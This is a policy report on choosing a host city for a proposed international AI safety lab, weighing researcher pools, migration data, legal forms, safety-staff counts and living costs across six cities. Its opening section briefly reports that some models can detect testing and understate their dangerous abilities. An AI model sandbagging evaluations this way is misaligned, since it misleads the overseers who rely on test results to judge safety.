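# Choosing where to put an international AI safety lab

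## What an international AI safety lab is and what its location decides

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides the field into four areas. Risk assessment means testing what a system can do and working out what damage could follow. Development research aims to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Control covers the tools for monitoring a running system and intervening when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures that still occur, such as by patching software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this is unsolved. For example, some models can tell when they are being tested and may then understate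 their dangerous abilities, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

An international AI safety lab would be a research body that several states fund and govern together. None exists yet. Its staff would do their own research, test advanced models, and produce methods that everyone can use. Elliot Jones's essay for Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives as examples benchmarks for how robust a model is, auditing tools, and datasets for measuring harmful bias. Companies may produce too few of these because their competitors would benefit too. The lab would need its own computing power and privileged access to companies' newest models and the data behind them.

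Governments already cooperate on AI safety, largely by writing documents together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) involved more than 100 experts and a panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. The Singapore document has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University. Nobody had to emigrate to take part in either, but a lab has to employ people in a particular country, under its laws.

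### Three things the lab is not

People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested it publicly at a Geneva summit in 2017. The label causes a good deal of confusion. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) notes that it could still mean training the most advanced models, developing useful applications or doing safety research, and that it could refer to a central facility, a network or just a way of pooling money.

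One common meaning of "international AI safety lab" is a joint project to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants to merge the existing frontier efforts into a single secure project. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a facility that would centralise frontier training runs. The lab discussed in this report would instead study systems that other people build, though it might train small models for experiments.

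A national AI safety institute also tests models, but for one government. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia, France, Singapore, the EU, the UK, the US and Kenya as members of an international network of these institutes. The members work together, but each institute still belongs to its own government.

An inspectorate would check whether states and companies obey agreed rules. The Future of Life Institute's plan includes one, backed by restrictions on chip imports. Only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. The lab would have no power to inspect anyone or enforce rules.

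### What the proposals say about place

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed version. *CERN for AI* (2024), by its researchers Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, asks the EU for €30–35 billion over three years and assumes a staff of 3,000. The proposed institution would be much bigger than the lab because it would build large models as well as study them, but the reasoning about location still applies. It would have one hub for people and between one and five separate hubs for computing, because the two have different needs. Data centres need space, steady clean power and fast connections. The researchers don't name cities, but they recommend that the talent hub have good transport links to neighbouring countries, AI researchers who already live there, a metropolitan setting where foreigners settle easily, and plenty of amenities.

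Juijn and colleagues argue for a single talent hub because AI talent is scarce. They cite a study that places 55% of top AI talent in the US and the UK, and companies, ministries and safety institutes all compete for the same people. If the lab spread its few hires over a dozen countries, they argue, it would lose the exchange of ideas that makes a cluster valuable. As a warning, they cite a European programme in which 16 member states train language models in their own languages on a budget that Juijn and colleagues consider hopelessly small. The scarcity seems real, but the claim about clustering relies heavily on Silicon Valley, and start-ups that want to be near investors are not obviously a good guide for a public laboratory.

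CFG's follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), still proposes a central facility for sensitive work, but now proposes that partner institutions across Europe carry out most of the open research. Part of the reason is political, since more countries would get research money on their own soil "without compromising on a single, optimal location".

Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposes a multilateral institute on the campus of an American research university, with satellite centres and remote participation. A large part of the argument is speed, because building from nothing could take years, while a university already has offices, administrators and researchers. The members would be "like-minded" countries that share democratic values, so the plan doesn't depend on whether Beijing would accept the host.

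The European academics Hoos and Irgens have their own version of the lab. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they call for a treaty, purely public money, physical concentration, and visiting scientists who take what they learn back home. They complain that the Commission has attached the CERN name to a series of supercomputers. Switzerland has launched a network, ICAIN, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also describes as a "CERN for AI", though it is decentralised by design.

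The Chatham House essay recommends no location, but it warns that safety researchers who join a new international body may end up further from the leading AI companies, and so be worse at spotting risks as they arise. Juijn and colleagues place the very top companies in San Francisco. CERN's founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality and international accessibility, according to Swissinfo. Much of the difficulty in siting the lab comes from the conflict between neutrality and being near the companies. A lab near the companies would probably be in the United States, which is one side of the main rivalry in AI, while a lab in Switzerland would be an ocean away from most of what it is supposed to study.

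### Is research even the bottleneck?

Some people who want binding international rules think another research centre would be a distraction. They argue that enforcement is missing, since companies already know of precautions that they don't take. A laboratory can invent a better precaution, but it can't make anyone adopt it, and it takes money and ministers' attention that could have gone to a treaty. In their view, governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

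The factual part of this is hard to dispute. Casper and Mindermann, who are not opposed to research, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that new methods won't be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and some accountability.

But a rule against releasing models above some level of danger requires a test that inspectors can use to measure danger, and the tests aren't good enough yet. Evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the world, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. It isn't clear that companies are filling the gap. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that safety research makes up about 2% of the AI industry's spending on research and development. That figure depends on what counts as safety, but it would have to be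 off by a lot to change that conclusion.

Chatham House argues that a research body could complement regulation but not replace it. This seems right, and the lab itself would need some enforcement behind it. It probably would not control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for access, and Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises of access mean much without legal requirements. This is a good reason to write rules as well as build the lab, but a much weaker reason not to build it.

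*Building big science from the bottom up* raises a different objection, to centralisation. It accepts that AI safety lacks the coordination of large scientific projects, but argues that the field would do better to organise itself from below than around a central facility. Anyone who agrees will favour several small sites or none at all.

### Three legal forms

Founders can set the lab up as a treaty organisation, a national body with foreign partners, or a private foundation. They make this choice early because it affects how much of a host state's law applies to the lab. A host state is a country where the lab has a site.

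States create a treaty organisation by signing and ratifying a convention. The usual model is CERN, which straddles the Franco-Swiss border, makes its own safety rules, and deals with its two host states through treaties on particular subjects, according to *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025). Each member state has one vote on its council. Members commit to at least seven years of funding, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The organisation also has privileges and immunities (some protection from national courts and authorities), which Chatham House credits with insulating it from political pressure. But international organisations typically take years to establish, and Petropoulos and colleagues reject the form for that reason.

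With a national body, one government sets up the lab under its own law and the others join by agreement. Stanford HAI examines the American options. The National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, can support an institute through a cooperative agreement, which is flexible and fairly quick but small. Its AI research institutes get up to $4 million a year each, enough for seven or eight people at the €500,000 a year per employee that Juijn and colleagues budget. A federally funded research and development centre, which the government owns and an outside organisation such as a university runs, can be far larger. SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford University manages, received $1.73 billion over five years. However, foreign researchers may not have access to the government's data. Countries can also share the funding on a modest scale. The American, Canadian and Mexican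 governments gave the Banff International Research Station, a mathematics institute in Canada, a total of $10–12 million over five years.

A private foundation is a non-profit under the host state's law, with its own board. The nearest example in the legal comparison that CFG commissioned is Imec, the Belgian chip research centre. A foundation is probably the quickest form to set up, and its board is free to set salaries. But it gives the lab no immunities, so immigration and export officials would treat it like any other employer. The funding states would control it only through contracts and board seats.

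The EU has its own variant, the joint undertaking, which Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to all of these. Their evidence is EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which was running ten months after it was proposed. But a lab can be legally established long before it has researchers. The EU's auditors found that in 2023 EuroHPC could recruit only 21 more people, for a total of 36. EuroHPC attributed this to a thin administration and the difficulty of finding rare specialists.

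### What follows from the choice of city

Six things follow from the choice of city, and founders who have only one or two of them in mind will settle the rest by accident:

- Researchers who already live nearby can join without moving. Everyone else has to weigh up a move, often with a family.
- Visa law in the host state determines which foreigners can come at all, and how long they wait.
- The host's rules on employment, tax and data apply to daily work, and so do export controls, which can restrict what one colleague may show another. A treaty organisation escapes some of this, as far as its agreement with the host allows.
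- Salaries and rents differ a great deal between cities. Electricity matters less, if the computers stand somewhere else.
- Staff can meet people from AI companies over lunch, or only on video calls.
- Some governments may refuse to pay for a lab on a rival's territory, or to let their scientists work there.

London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Zurich, Paris, Montreal and Singapore ("the six cities") are plausible candidates, and no two have the same strengths on that list. An invented lab with 200 technical staff can illustrate the differences. It recruits 100 of them from outside the host country, including 20 Chinese citizens. At €500,000 per person, staff would cost €100 million a year, before any spending on computing. The lab has to persuade 100 people to move countries and get permission for most of them to work. For the 20 Chinese citizens, it may also have to satisfy the host's security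 officials, and perhaps China's.

Founders would do well to start by finding out where the researchers are now, who would move, and what living in each city would cost them. The answers show how much talent the lab would lose by choosing a second-best city, and so whether to put everyone on one campus, open several sites or allow remote work. The next questions are legal ones about visas, the agreement with the host state, export controls, and the admission of scientists from China and other rival states. After that, the founders have to find out which hosts the United States and China would both accept before they score the candidates and run a contest between the governments that want the lab. It is easier to get an answer from a government about two named cities than about every possible location, which is a reason to leave the politics until this stage even though a veto would rule out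 a city whatever its other merits.

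## Measuring the pool of researchers in each city

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so estimating how many live in London or Montreal means counting conference papers, patents, code or job profiles. Each source covers different people. A professor who publishes constantly will appear in almost any count, while an engineer at OpenAI who publishes nothing may appear only on LinkedIn. The lab mostly wants people who already work on AI safety, who are the hardest to count because many of them don't use that label.

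### Authors and inventors

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the broadest count. It uses data from a company called Zeki, which looks for people with visible output in AI (research, datasets, new models) and assigns them to countries. Zeki leaves out China. The United States has by far the most people on this measure, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. These are the figures for the countries that contain the six cities:

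| Country | Authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Share with a PhD | Net flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | 42% | +26.00 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | 51% | +5.17 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | 37% | −7.08 |
| France | 18,820 | 27.5 | 41% | +0.08 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | 44% | +0.25 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 36% | −2.58 |

Switzerland and Singapore have the most researchers per head of the countries in the ranking. Their governments will mention this in a bid, but it should carry little weight with the founders. A lab with 100 local posts to fill needs enough candidates, and the size of the rest of the population makes little difference.

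The PhD column matters more than the raw count, on which Britain and Canada are almost level. Britain has about 17,600 people with doctorates and Canada about 11,500. Germany, which would matter if Berlin made a bid, has more people listed than Britain but only about 12,500 with doctorates. A doctorate is a crude test, since some very good safety researchers never finished one. Still, the count includes many people who work on medical applications, computer vision or ordinary software, most of whom would not be candidates for the lab.

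There is also some reason to doubt Zeki's coverage. It counts 6,280 authors and inventors in Japan and 5,960 in South Korea, both fewer than in Singapore, which has a small fraction of their populations. It seems more likely that Zeki finds people more easily in countries where they work and publish in English than that Singapore is really that strong. This bias would make four or five of the six cities look stronger than they are.

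### Who is moving

Net flow in the table means arrivals minus departures, as a rolling average over twelve months. Stanford HAI gives no unit, but every figure is a whole number divided by twelve, so the unit is probably people per month. If so, over the year the United States gained about 310 people, Britain 62, Switzerland 3 and France 1, while Singapore lost 31 and Canada 85.

The American figure has fallen sharply from its 2022 peak of 324.6, or nearly 3,900 people a year on the same reading. The United States still attracts more of these people than it loses.

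The flows for the other five countries are too small to affect the choice. Canada's loss is about 0.3% of its pool, and LinkedIn's data in the same report's economy chapter show a gain instead. Those data cover members whose profiles show AI skills or jobs. By that measure, Canada gained 1.23 people per 10,000 members in 2025, about the same as the United States, while Singapore gained 1.36, Switzerland 1.72 and Britain 1.04. But a second LinkedIn chart in the Stanford HAI report ends with Canada at only 0.07. Canada could be attracting people who use AI and losing people who invent it, but the evidence is too inconsistent to hold emigration against Montreal or to credit it with immigration.

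More important for the lab, Stanford HAI finds that arrivals and departures are both falling, so researchers increasingly stay in their own country or region. The example lab has to move 100 people to another country when fewer researchers are making such moves. How many would agree to come depends on pay, families and visas.

### Conference authors, and the missing Chinese

The AI Index's data exclude China, so they can't support its claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) includes China, and its findings are very different.

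NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. The study follows more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current job. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States.

Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the study's career data come from OpenReview, the website through which authors submit their papers. Authors enter their own career histories there. The study's researchers used AI tools to process the data and had people check the results. The sample covers about 40% of all the authors, and those who keep a complete profile may differ from those who don't. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so the change in method could account for part of the swing, though a swing this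 large is hard to attribute entirely to method.

More seriously, conference counts miss people who don't publish. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025, and universities produced one. The leading companies also disclose less and less about how they build their models, so someone who spends the year training a frontier model may not publish a paper about it. NeurIPS counts therefore probably understate the number of researchers in San Francisco and London, where much of the work happens inside companies, and favour places with big universities. Google ranked first in 2022 and Peking University ranks first now, which may reflect Google's researchers publishing less as well as Peking's publishing more.

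The Carnegie study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures aren't directly comparable with Zeki's 310, because the study compares the country where each person took a first degree with the country where they work now, and so adds up many years of migration. For example, it still counts someone who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford in 2012.

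This comparison shows that any host would depend on Chinese-trained researchers. Of the authors in the sample, 57% took their first degree in China, and 69% of that group now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. Among authors who work in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points. The example lab's assumption of 20 Chinese citizens among 100 foreign recruits is, if anything, low.

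Founders should be careful with rankings of individual institutions. Peking University comes first in the Carnegie ranking but third in AI World's ranking of the same conference, behind Tsinghua University in first place and Google in second. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* includes the AI World ranking. AI World, a European data project, counts every affiliation on a paper, so a researcher with both a university post and a company job counts for both employers.

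ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped off Carnegie's institutional ranking between 2022 and 2025, while the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. These changes are a good sign for Singapore, but they don't show that Zurich lost researchers, because a university can keep all its researchers and still fall in the ranking when Chinese universities grow quickly. Europe as a whole became slightly more attractive as a place to work, although it keeps only 60% of the researchers it educates, compared with 89% for the United States.

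### From countries to cities

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) analysed the affiliations on every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs, which leaves out London, Paris, Zurich and Montreal. It also singled out both Singaporean universities as strong performers outside China and the United States.

National totals overstate the pool of researchers in some cities more than in others. Singapore is a city-state, so all of its 6,610 authors and inventors live within commuting distance. To match that number, the Bay Area would need 3% of the American total, London 19% of the British, Montreal 21% of the Canadian, Paris 35% of the French and Zurich 66% of the Swiss. The Bay Area and London surely have enough. Paris very probably does too, because so much French research happens around the capital. Canada's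 researchers are also spread across Toronto, Edmonton and Vancouver, so Montreal might be roughly level with Singapore. Zurich most likely falls short because Switzerland also has researchers in Lausanne, Geneva and Basel, though the country is compact enough for some of them to commute by train. Singapore may well rank in the middle when cities are compared, although it comes last in the national table.

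The employers in each city matter as much as the totals, since they determine what kind of researcher lives there.

The Bay Area has Stanford and Berkeley, and the head offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI and Google alone released 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025, although that total includes work by Google's London subsidiary, DeepMind.

DeepMind is London's main asset. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their London offices in 2026. University College London and Imperial College are in the city, and Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away by train. London also has the national safety institute, the UK AI Security Institute, which employs the kind of people the lab would want to hire.

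Paris has Mistral, the best-known European developer of large language models, and a long-standing Meta research laboratory. It also has a large public research base, including the national computing institute Inria, the École normale supérieure and the universities on the Saclay plateau south of the city. France's national AI safety institute is a partnership of existing bodies and has no large research campus of its own.

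AI research in Montreal centers largely on Mila, the academic institute that Yoshua Bengio founded with researchers from the Université de Montréal and McGill. Google and Microsoft have had research groups in the city, partly to be near it. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI systems. A lab in Montreal would have access to a serious academic community with an unusual interest in safety, but it would depend heavily on Mila and, to some extent, on Bengio himself.

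Zurich has ETH, one of Europe's strongest technical universities, and a very large Google engineering office. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there to hire from the same pool. Two big universities dominate Singapore's pool, and one of them, Nanyang, hosts the national AI safety institute. A state-backed programme in the city also builds SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages. Many American and Chinese technology companies have regional offices in Singapore, but they do most of their frontier research elsewhere.

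### How many people work on safety

Safety specialists are a very small share of AI researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that do technical safety research and estimates the full-time staff of each. The total is about 600 people worldwide, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. For comparison, NeurIPS had more than 25,000 authors in a single year.

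The list has no column for location, but the head offices of most of the organisations are well known. Assigning each organisation's staff to its head office gives a rough map:

| City | Technical safety staff | Largest groups on the list |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | about 265 | Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29) |
| London | about 120 | UK AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19) |
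| Montreal | 10 | LawZero (10) |
| Zurich | 3 | Lakera (3) |
| Paris | 0 | none |
| Singapore | 0 | none |

METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, Goodfire studies what happens inside them, and Lakera is a security company. The Bay Area has a bit under half of the world's AI safety researchers and London has about a fifth. These figures slightly overstate London's share and understate the Bay Area's, because some of DeepMind's safety researchers work in California.

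The zeros can't be literally true. The analysis counts only people at organisations known for safety work, which were found by web search and with an AI research tool, and it estimates staff numbers from their websites. Readers soon pointed out gaps. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wrote that the centre's entry of 10 should be nearer 18, that Chinese groups were largely missing, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that. Someone at Inria or Nanyang who works on making models robust to attack would not be counted. The omissions are probably worse outside the English-speaking world, so the map exaggerates the lead of London and the Bay Area. But the order would change only if hundreds of people were missing and nearly all of them lived in the other four cities.

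The example lab's 200 technical staff would equal a third of the whole counted field. The analysis estimates that the field has recently grown by 21% a year, which adds about 125 people annually, so the lab would employ more people than the field gains in a year. A London lab that filled its 100 local posts with existing specialists would have to hire most of those in the city. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research would lose about half their staff, and the world would gain very little extra safety research.

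The lab therefore has to recruit many of its people from general machine learning and train them in safety. This is realistic, since much safety research uses the same skills and most academics who publish on it come from ordinary university departments. It also makes Paris, Zurich and Singapore plausible locations, which they would not be if the lab could hire only existing specialists. If the lab needs perhaps 50 experienced specialists to lead teams and 150 good researchers to join them, a city with a strong university and few specialists could host it, as long as the lab can persuade the 50 to move there, mostly from London or the Bay Area.

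### AI companies as neighbours

Nearby AI companies help the lab recruit. People who have trained frontier models know things that no published paper contains, and researchers who are tired of commercial pressure can join the lab without moving house or changing their children's school. Informal contact with the companies' staff also helps. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so outsiders often learn how these systems work by talking to the people who built them.

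Being close to AI companies is less useful for getting access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, though its head office is 5,000 miles from theirs. It had agreements with the companies and the backing of a government. Without such an agreement, a lab in San Francisco would have no better access than one in Singapore. A few kinds of work, such as examining a model's weights on a company's secure machines, may be easier in person, but staff can fly out for those.

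The main argument against putting the lab near AI companies is that they could poach its staff. A researcher who can join the lab without moving house or changing their children's school can leave for a nearby company just as easily. Companies can offer shares that may multiply in value, which a public laboratory can't match. They need such offers to keep their own staff too, and Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are handing out shares to retain engineers. The lab could end up training researchers at public expense and losing the best of them in their third year, just as they become useful.

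Dependence is harder to see from outside. If most of the lab's staff expect their next job to be at one of three nearby companies, they have a reason to go easy on those companies' models. Even an honest researcher might word a finding more gently or choose a project that won't annoy anyone. The companies also control access, and they could grant more of it to a lab that is pleasant to deal with. No one has measured the size of this effect in AI safety, but other regulated industries have had the same trouble with staff who move between inspectors and the companies they inspect.

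Moving the lab away from the companies wouldn't solve either problem, because companies go where the researchers are. Late in 2024 OpenAI hired three well-known researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened a Zurich office for them. By the summer of 2025 Meta had hired all three. Companies would also recruit from a lab in Zurich or Montreal if it became good at its work, and a company that wants someone badly enough will let them work from wherever they live.

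Poaching is more a reason to pay well and expect turnover than a reason to avoid a city. The lab could hire some people on three- or four-year terms and take others on secondment from universities, so that departures don't wreck its projects. It could also bar staff from evaluating a company with which they are discussing a job. The Bay Area would still be the worst of the six places for retention, because it has the most employers that could outbid the lab. Researchers in Montreal or Singapore have fewer other employers to choose from, but that will deter some candidates from moving there, particularly those with a partner who also works in AI.

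## Estimating who would move and what living there costs

The example lab needs 100 people to move to another country. The best evidence on where AI researchers would go is a 2019 survey, and much has changed since then. Living costs are easier to estimate, at least roughly.

### Where AI researchers said they would go

*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) completed the survey in September and October 2019. One question asked which of the listed countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years, for work or study, and they could choose several.

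| Country | Non-residents who might move there | All respondents who live there or might move |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 78% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 43% |
| Canada | 28% | 31% |
| Switzerland | 25% | 29% |
| France | 16% | 21% |
| Singapore | 8% | 9% |

As a rough estimate, if everyone who named a country had a 25% chance of moving there, the lab would have to approach about 1,100 researchers to bring 100 to Britain, 1,600 for Switzerland, and 5,000 for Singapore. A real job offer would raise everyone's chances, so the ratios between countries are more useful than the totals. Even the ratios are unreliable for countries next to each other in the table. For example, the gap between Canada and Switzerland is within the survey's margin of error.

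The averages hide large differences between groups. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the same answers by where people took their first degree, a rough stand-in for nationality. At least 53% of every group might move to the United States, and Britain also had broad appeal. France and Switzerland appealed mainly to people who had studied elsewhere in Europe, and least to those with American or Chinese degrees. That is a problem for Paris and Zurich, because so many people in the field took their first degree in China. China attracted 53% of people who had studied there, but only around 5% of others.

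Researchers already living in the United States were the least willing to move. Of these, 37% named no country they would move to, compared with 14–17% of those in Britain, Canada and Switzerland. If the 2019 pattern still holds, the lab will find it easier to persuade experienced safety specialists to move from London than from the Bay Area.

Respondents also said what mattered to them when they considered moving abroad. Good professional opportunities were the most common answer (91%), followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and friends or family in the destination (60%). Fewer chose easy immigration or incentives to come (47%), or immigration trouble where they already lived (24%). Respondents in Asia were much less likely to choose the political climate (41%) or friends and family (36%).

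Founders can offer good colleagues, interesting work and plenty of computing power in any of the six cities, but they can't change where someone's parents live. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of 254 people with recent AI doctorates from American universities, 43 of whom had left the country. Of those 43, 60% said job opportunities abroad had been extremely relevant to their decision, and 57% said the same of family obligations. The group is tiny, but the result is believable.

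The 2019 survey's list of reasons did not include pay or living costs, so its results cannot show whether either mattered to respondents. Aiken and colleagues did offer salary as an answer, but they left it off their chart because either few people chose it or people who stayed and people who left chose it at similar rates.

Far more people say they might move than actually do. In 2019, 63% of the respondents in the United States named at least one country they said they had a fair chance of moving to within three years. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) tracks graduates for up to 15 years after their doctorates and finds that most stay in the United States even over that period.

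### Whether the 2019 answers still hold

The survey predates the pandemic, ChatGPT and the second Trump administration. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers the same questions since. Most of the newer surveys cover American scientists in other fields, and they suggest that the United States has become less attractive.

The most alarming figure, and the least reliable, comes from a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*. Of the roughly 1,600 people who answered, 75% were considering leaving the United States, according to Eos' *Majority of polled scientists considering leaving United States, signaling brain drain*. *Nature* found them through its own website, newsletter and social media, and one of its editors told reporters that they were not a representative sample, according to Mahoning Matters. People who were angry about the funding cuts had more reason to respond.

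Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) have a better sample in *Before the Exodus*, because they assembled it before the cuts began, for a study of how laboratories are managed. In March 2025 they asked 916 young biomedical scientists about their current plans and their plans six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points. The response rate was only 8.3%, and people may misremember how they felt half a year ago. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the fall was about twice as large among non-citizens as among citizens. It also finds that data on where recent physics PhDs actually are fit the same trend.

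In a 2026 survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, cited in ITIF (2026), 13% said their labs had lost researchers to other countries. The shift is probably smaller among AI researchers, because an engineer at Anthropic doesn't depend on federal grants the way biomedical scientists do.

Data on technology workers show a similar but weaker trend. Slightly more of them now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, according to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*. Moves have slowed in both directions, but moves to the United States have slowed more. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) reports that 12% fewer AI workers crossed a border in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI was the only kind of talent in which the United States did not extend its lead. The consultancy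 defines AI talent broadly, as graduates with at least one AI-related skill.

The new data on France conflict. Science|Business reports figures from Interface, a Berlin think tank, in which France lost 45% of its AI researchers and engineers in 2025 while Germany gained 65%. Learning News' *Europe draws US tech talent* lists France as the largest net destination for American tech workers. Both use data from Revelio Labs. The two groups of workers differ, but it's very hard to believe that nearly half of a country's AI researchers left or changed profession in a year. A change in how Revelio classifies profiles seems more likely. French long-term talent visas fell by 7.9%, which is a more plausible measure of any decline. The 45% figure is not a good reason for founders to mark Paris down.

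The United States therefore probably still ranks first, but by a smaller margin than in 2019. For the other five countries, no newer evidence is good enough to replace the old ranking. Founders should also be wary of choosing a city based on current opinion. Two thirds of researchers care about the political climate, and Azoulay and colleagues found a large shift in opinion within six months, but the lab would have to stay in its location for decades.

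### The same salary in six cities

Suppose the lab pays a researcher €150,000 a year before tax. The researcher has two children and a partner who hasn't found work yet, and the family rents an ordinary three-bedroom flat. The calculation below applies each country's 2025 tax and social security rules, leaves out child benefits, and converts currencies at rates from late 2025.

The rents are assumptions about what a newcomer would pay each month: £2,700 in London, $5,000 in the Bay Area, 3,700 francs in Zurich, €2,700 in Paris, C$2,400 in Montreal and S$5,900 in Singapore. Average rents would be too low for Zurich and Montreal, where many long-standing tenants pay far less than the market rate. The price levels for everything except housing are also rough assumptions. Amounts in the table are in thousands of euros, except in the last column.

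| City | Take-home pay | Rent | Left over | Other prices (Paris = 100) | Salary for equal purchasing power | Yearly bill for 200 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 93 | 37 | 56 | 110 | 194 | €44m |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 112 | 52 | 60 | 125 | 195 | €46m |
| Zurich | 109 | 48 | 61 | 150 | 218 | €47m |
| Paris | 104 | 32 | 72 | 100 | 150 | €44m |
| Montreal | 91 | 18 | 73 | 95 | 141 | €30m |
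| Singapore | 133 | 47 | 86 | 100 | 133 | €27m |

The last two columns show what it would cost to give every family the standard of living that €150,000 buys in Paris. In London, for example, the family has €56,000 left after tax and rent. It would need about €79,000 to match the €72,000 left in Paris, because prices other than rent are 10% higher in London. Tax and national insurance take 47% of each extra pound at this level, so the salary has to rise by about €44,000. The lab also pays employer's contributions of about €28,000, which brings the cost to €222,000 per person, or €44 million for 200 people.

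Paris is cheap for the researcher but not for the lab, because employers' social contributions in France add nearly half to a salary of this size. The Zurich take-home figure is after compulsory health insurance, and the Bay Area bill is based on the lab paying for the family's insurance.

The cost differences between London, the Bay Area, Zurich and Paris are much smaller than the likely error in the assumptions, so founders can reasonably treat those four as equally expensive. Montreal and Singapore are about €15 million a year cheaper, and moderate errors in the rent estimates wouldn't close that gap.

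Childcare and school fees could change this comparison. British parents lose most of their entitlement to free nursery hours if either of them earns more than £100,000, as this researcher does, and a full-time place for a baby in London can cost £20,000 a year. Quebec has subsidised places for less than C$10 a day, for families that can find one. In Singapore, many foreign families use international schools. If each of the 100 foreign recruits sent two children to one, at S$35,000 per child, the fees would total nearly €5 million a year, about a third of Singapore's saving. Singapore would lose much of its advantage if the lab were a treaty organisation whose staff paid no national income tax, since its taxes are already low.

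### How much cost matters when companies pay more

Juijn and colleagues budget €500,000 per employee, which would let the lab afford any of the six cities, though €15 million a year would still pay for a lot of research.

The saving would not let the lab compete with AI companies on pay. Suppose a company offers €600,000 a year, partly in shares. If the lab spent in Montreal the €44 million it would spend in London, it could pay each person about €207,000, roughly a third of the company's offer. Euronews' *The AI brain drain* (2026) says that shares are decisive for many senior engineers and that researchers who want to work on the largest models go where those models are.

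Most people who join the lab will have chosen to accept less than a company would pay them. The lab has a better chance of recruiting academics. European associate professors earn half as much as those at top American institutions, even after adjusting for prices, according to Fortune (2025). The lab could easily beat a European university's salary and might roughly match an American one.

For senior researchers, colleagues probably matter more than rent. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* recommends hiring a few famous people first, as the British and American safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, because others will want to work with them. This could help most in a city that researchers wouldn't otherwise consider. But those few people have unusual power over the choice of city, so founders should ask them where they would live before committing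 to one.

Living costs hurt junior staff much more than senior staff, because a flat costs the same whoever rents it. Rent on the London family's flat takes about 40% of take-home pay on a salary of €150,000, and would take almost 80% on €60,000. In Montreal, a family on €60,000 would pay about 40%, the same share as the senior researcher's family in London. Young people without children can share a flat, but a lab that relies on this will lose some of them when they start families.

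MATS Research, a non-profit that trains new AI safety researchers, gives its autumn 2026 fellows in Berkeley and London free housing and meals in addition to $5,000 a month. The lab could do something similar for permanent staff. A housing allowance of €1,000 a month for 50 junior researchers would cost €600,000 a year, a very small part of the cost gap between London and Montreal.

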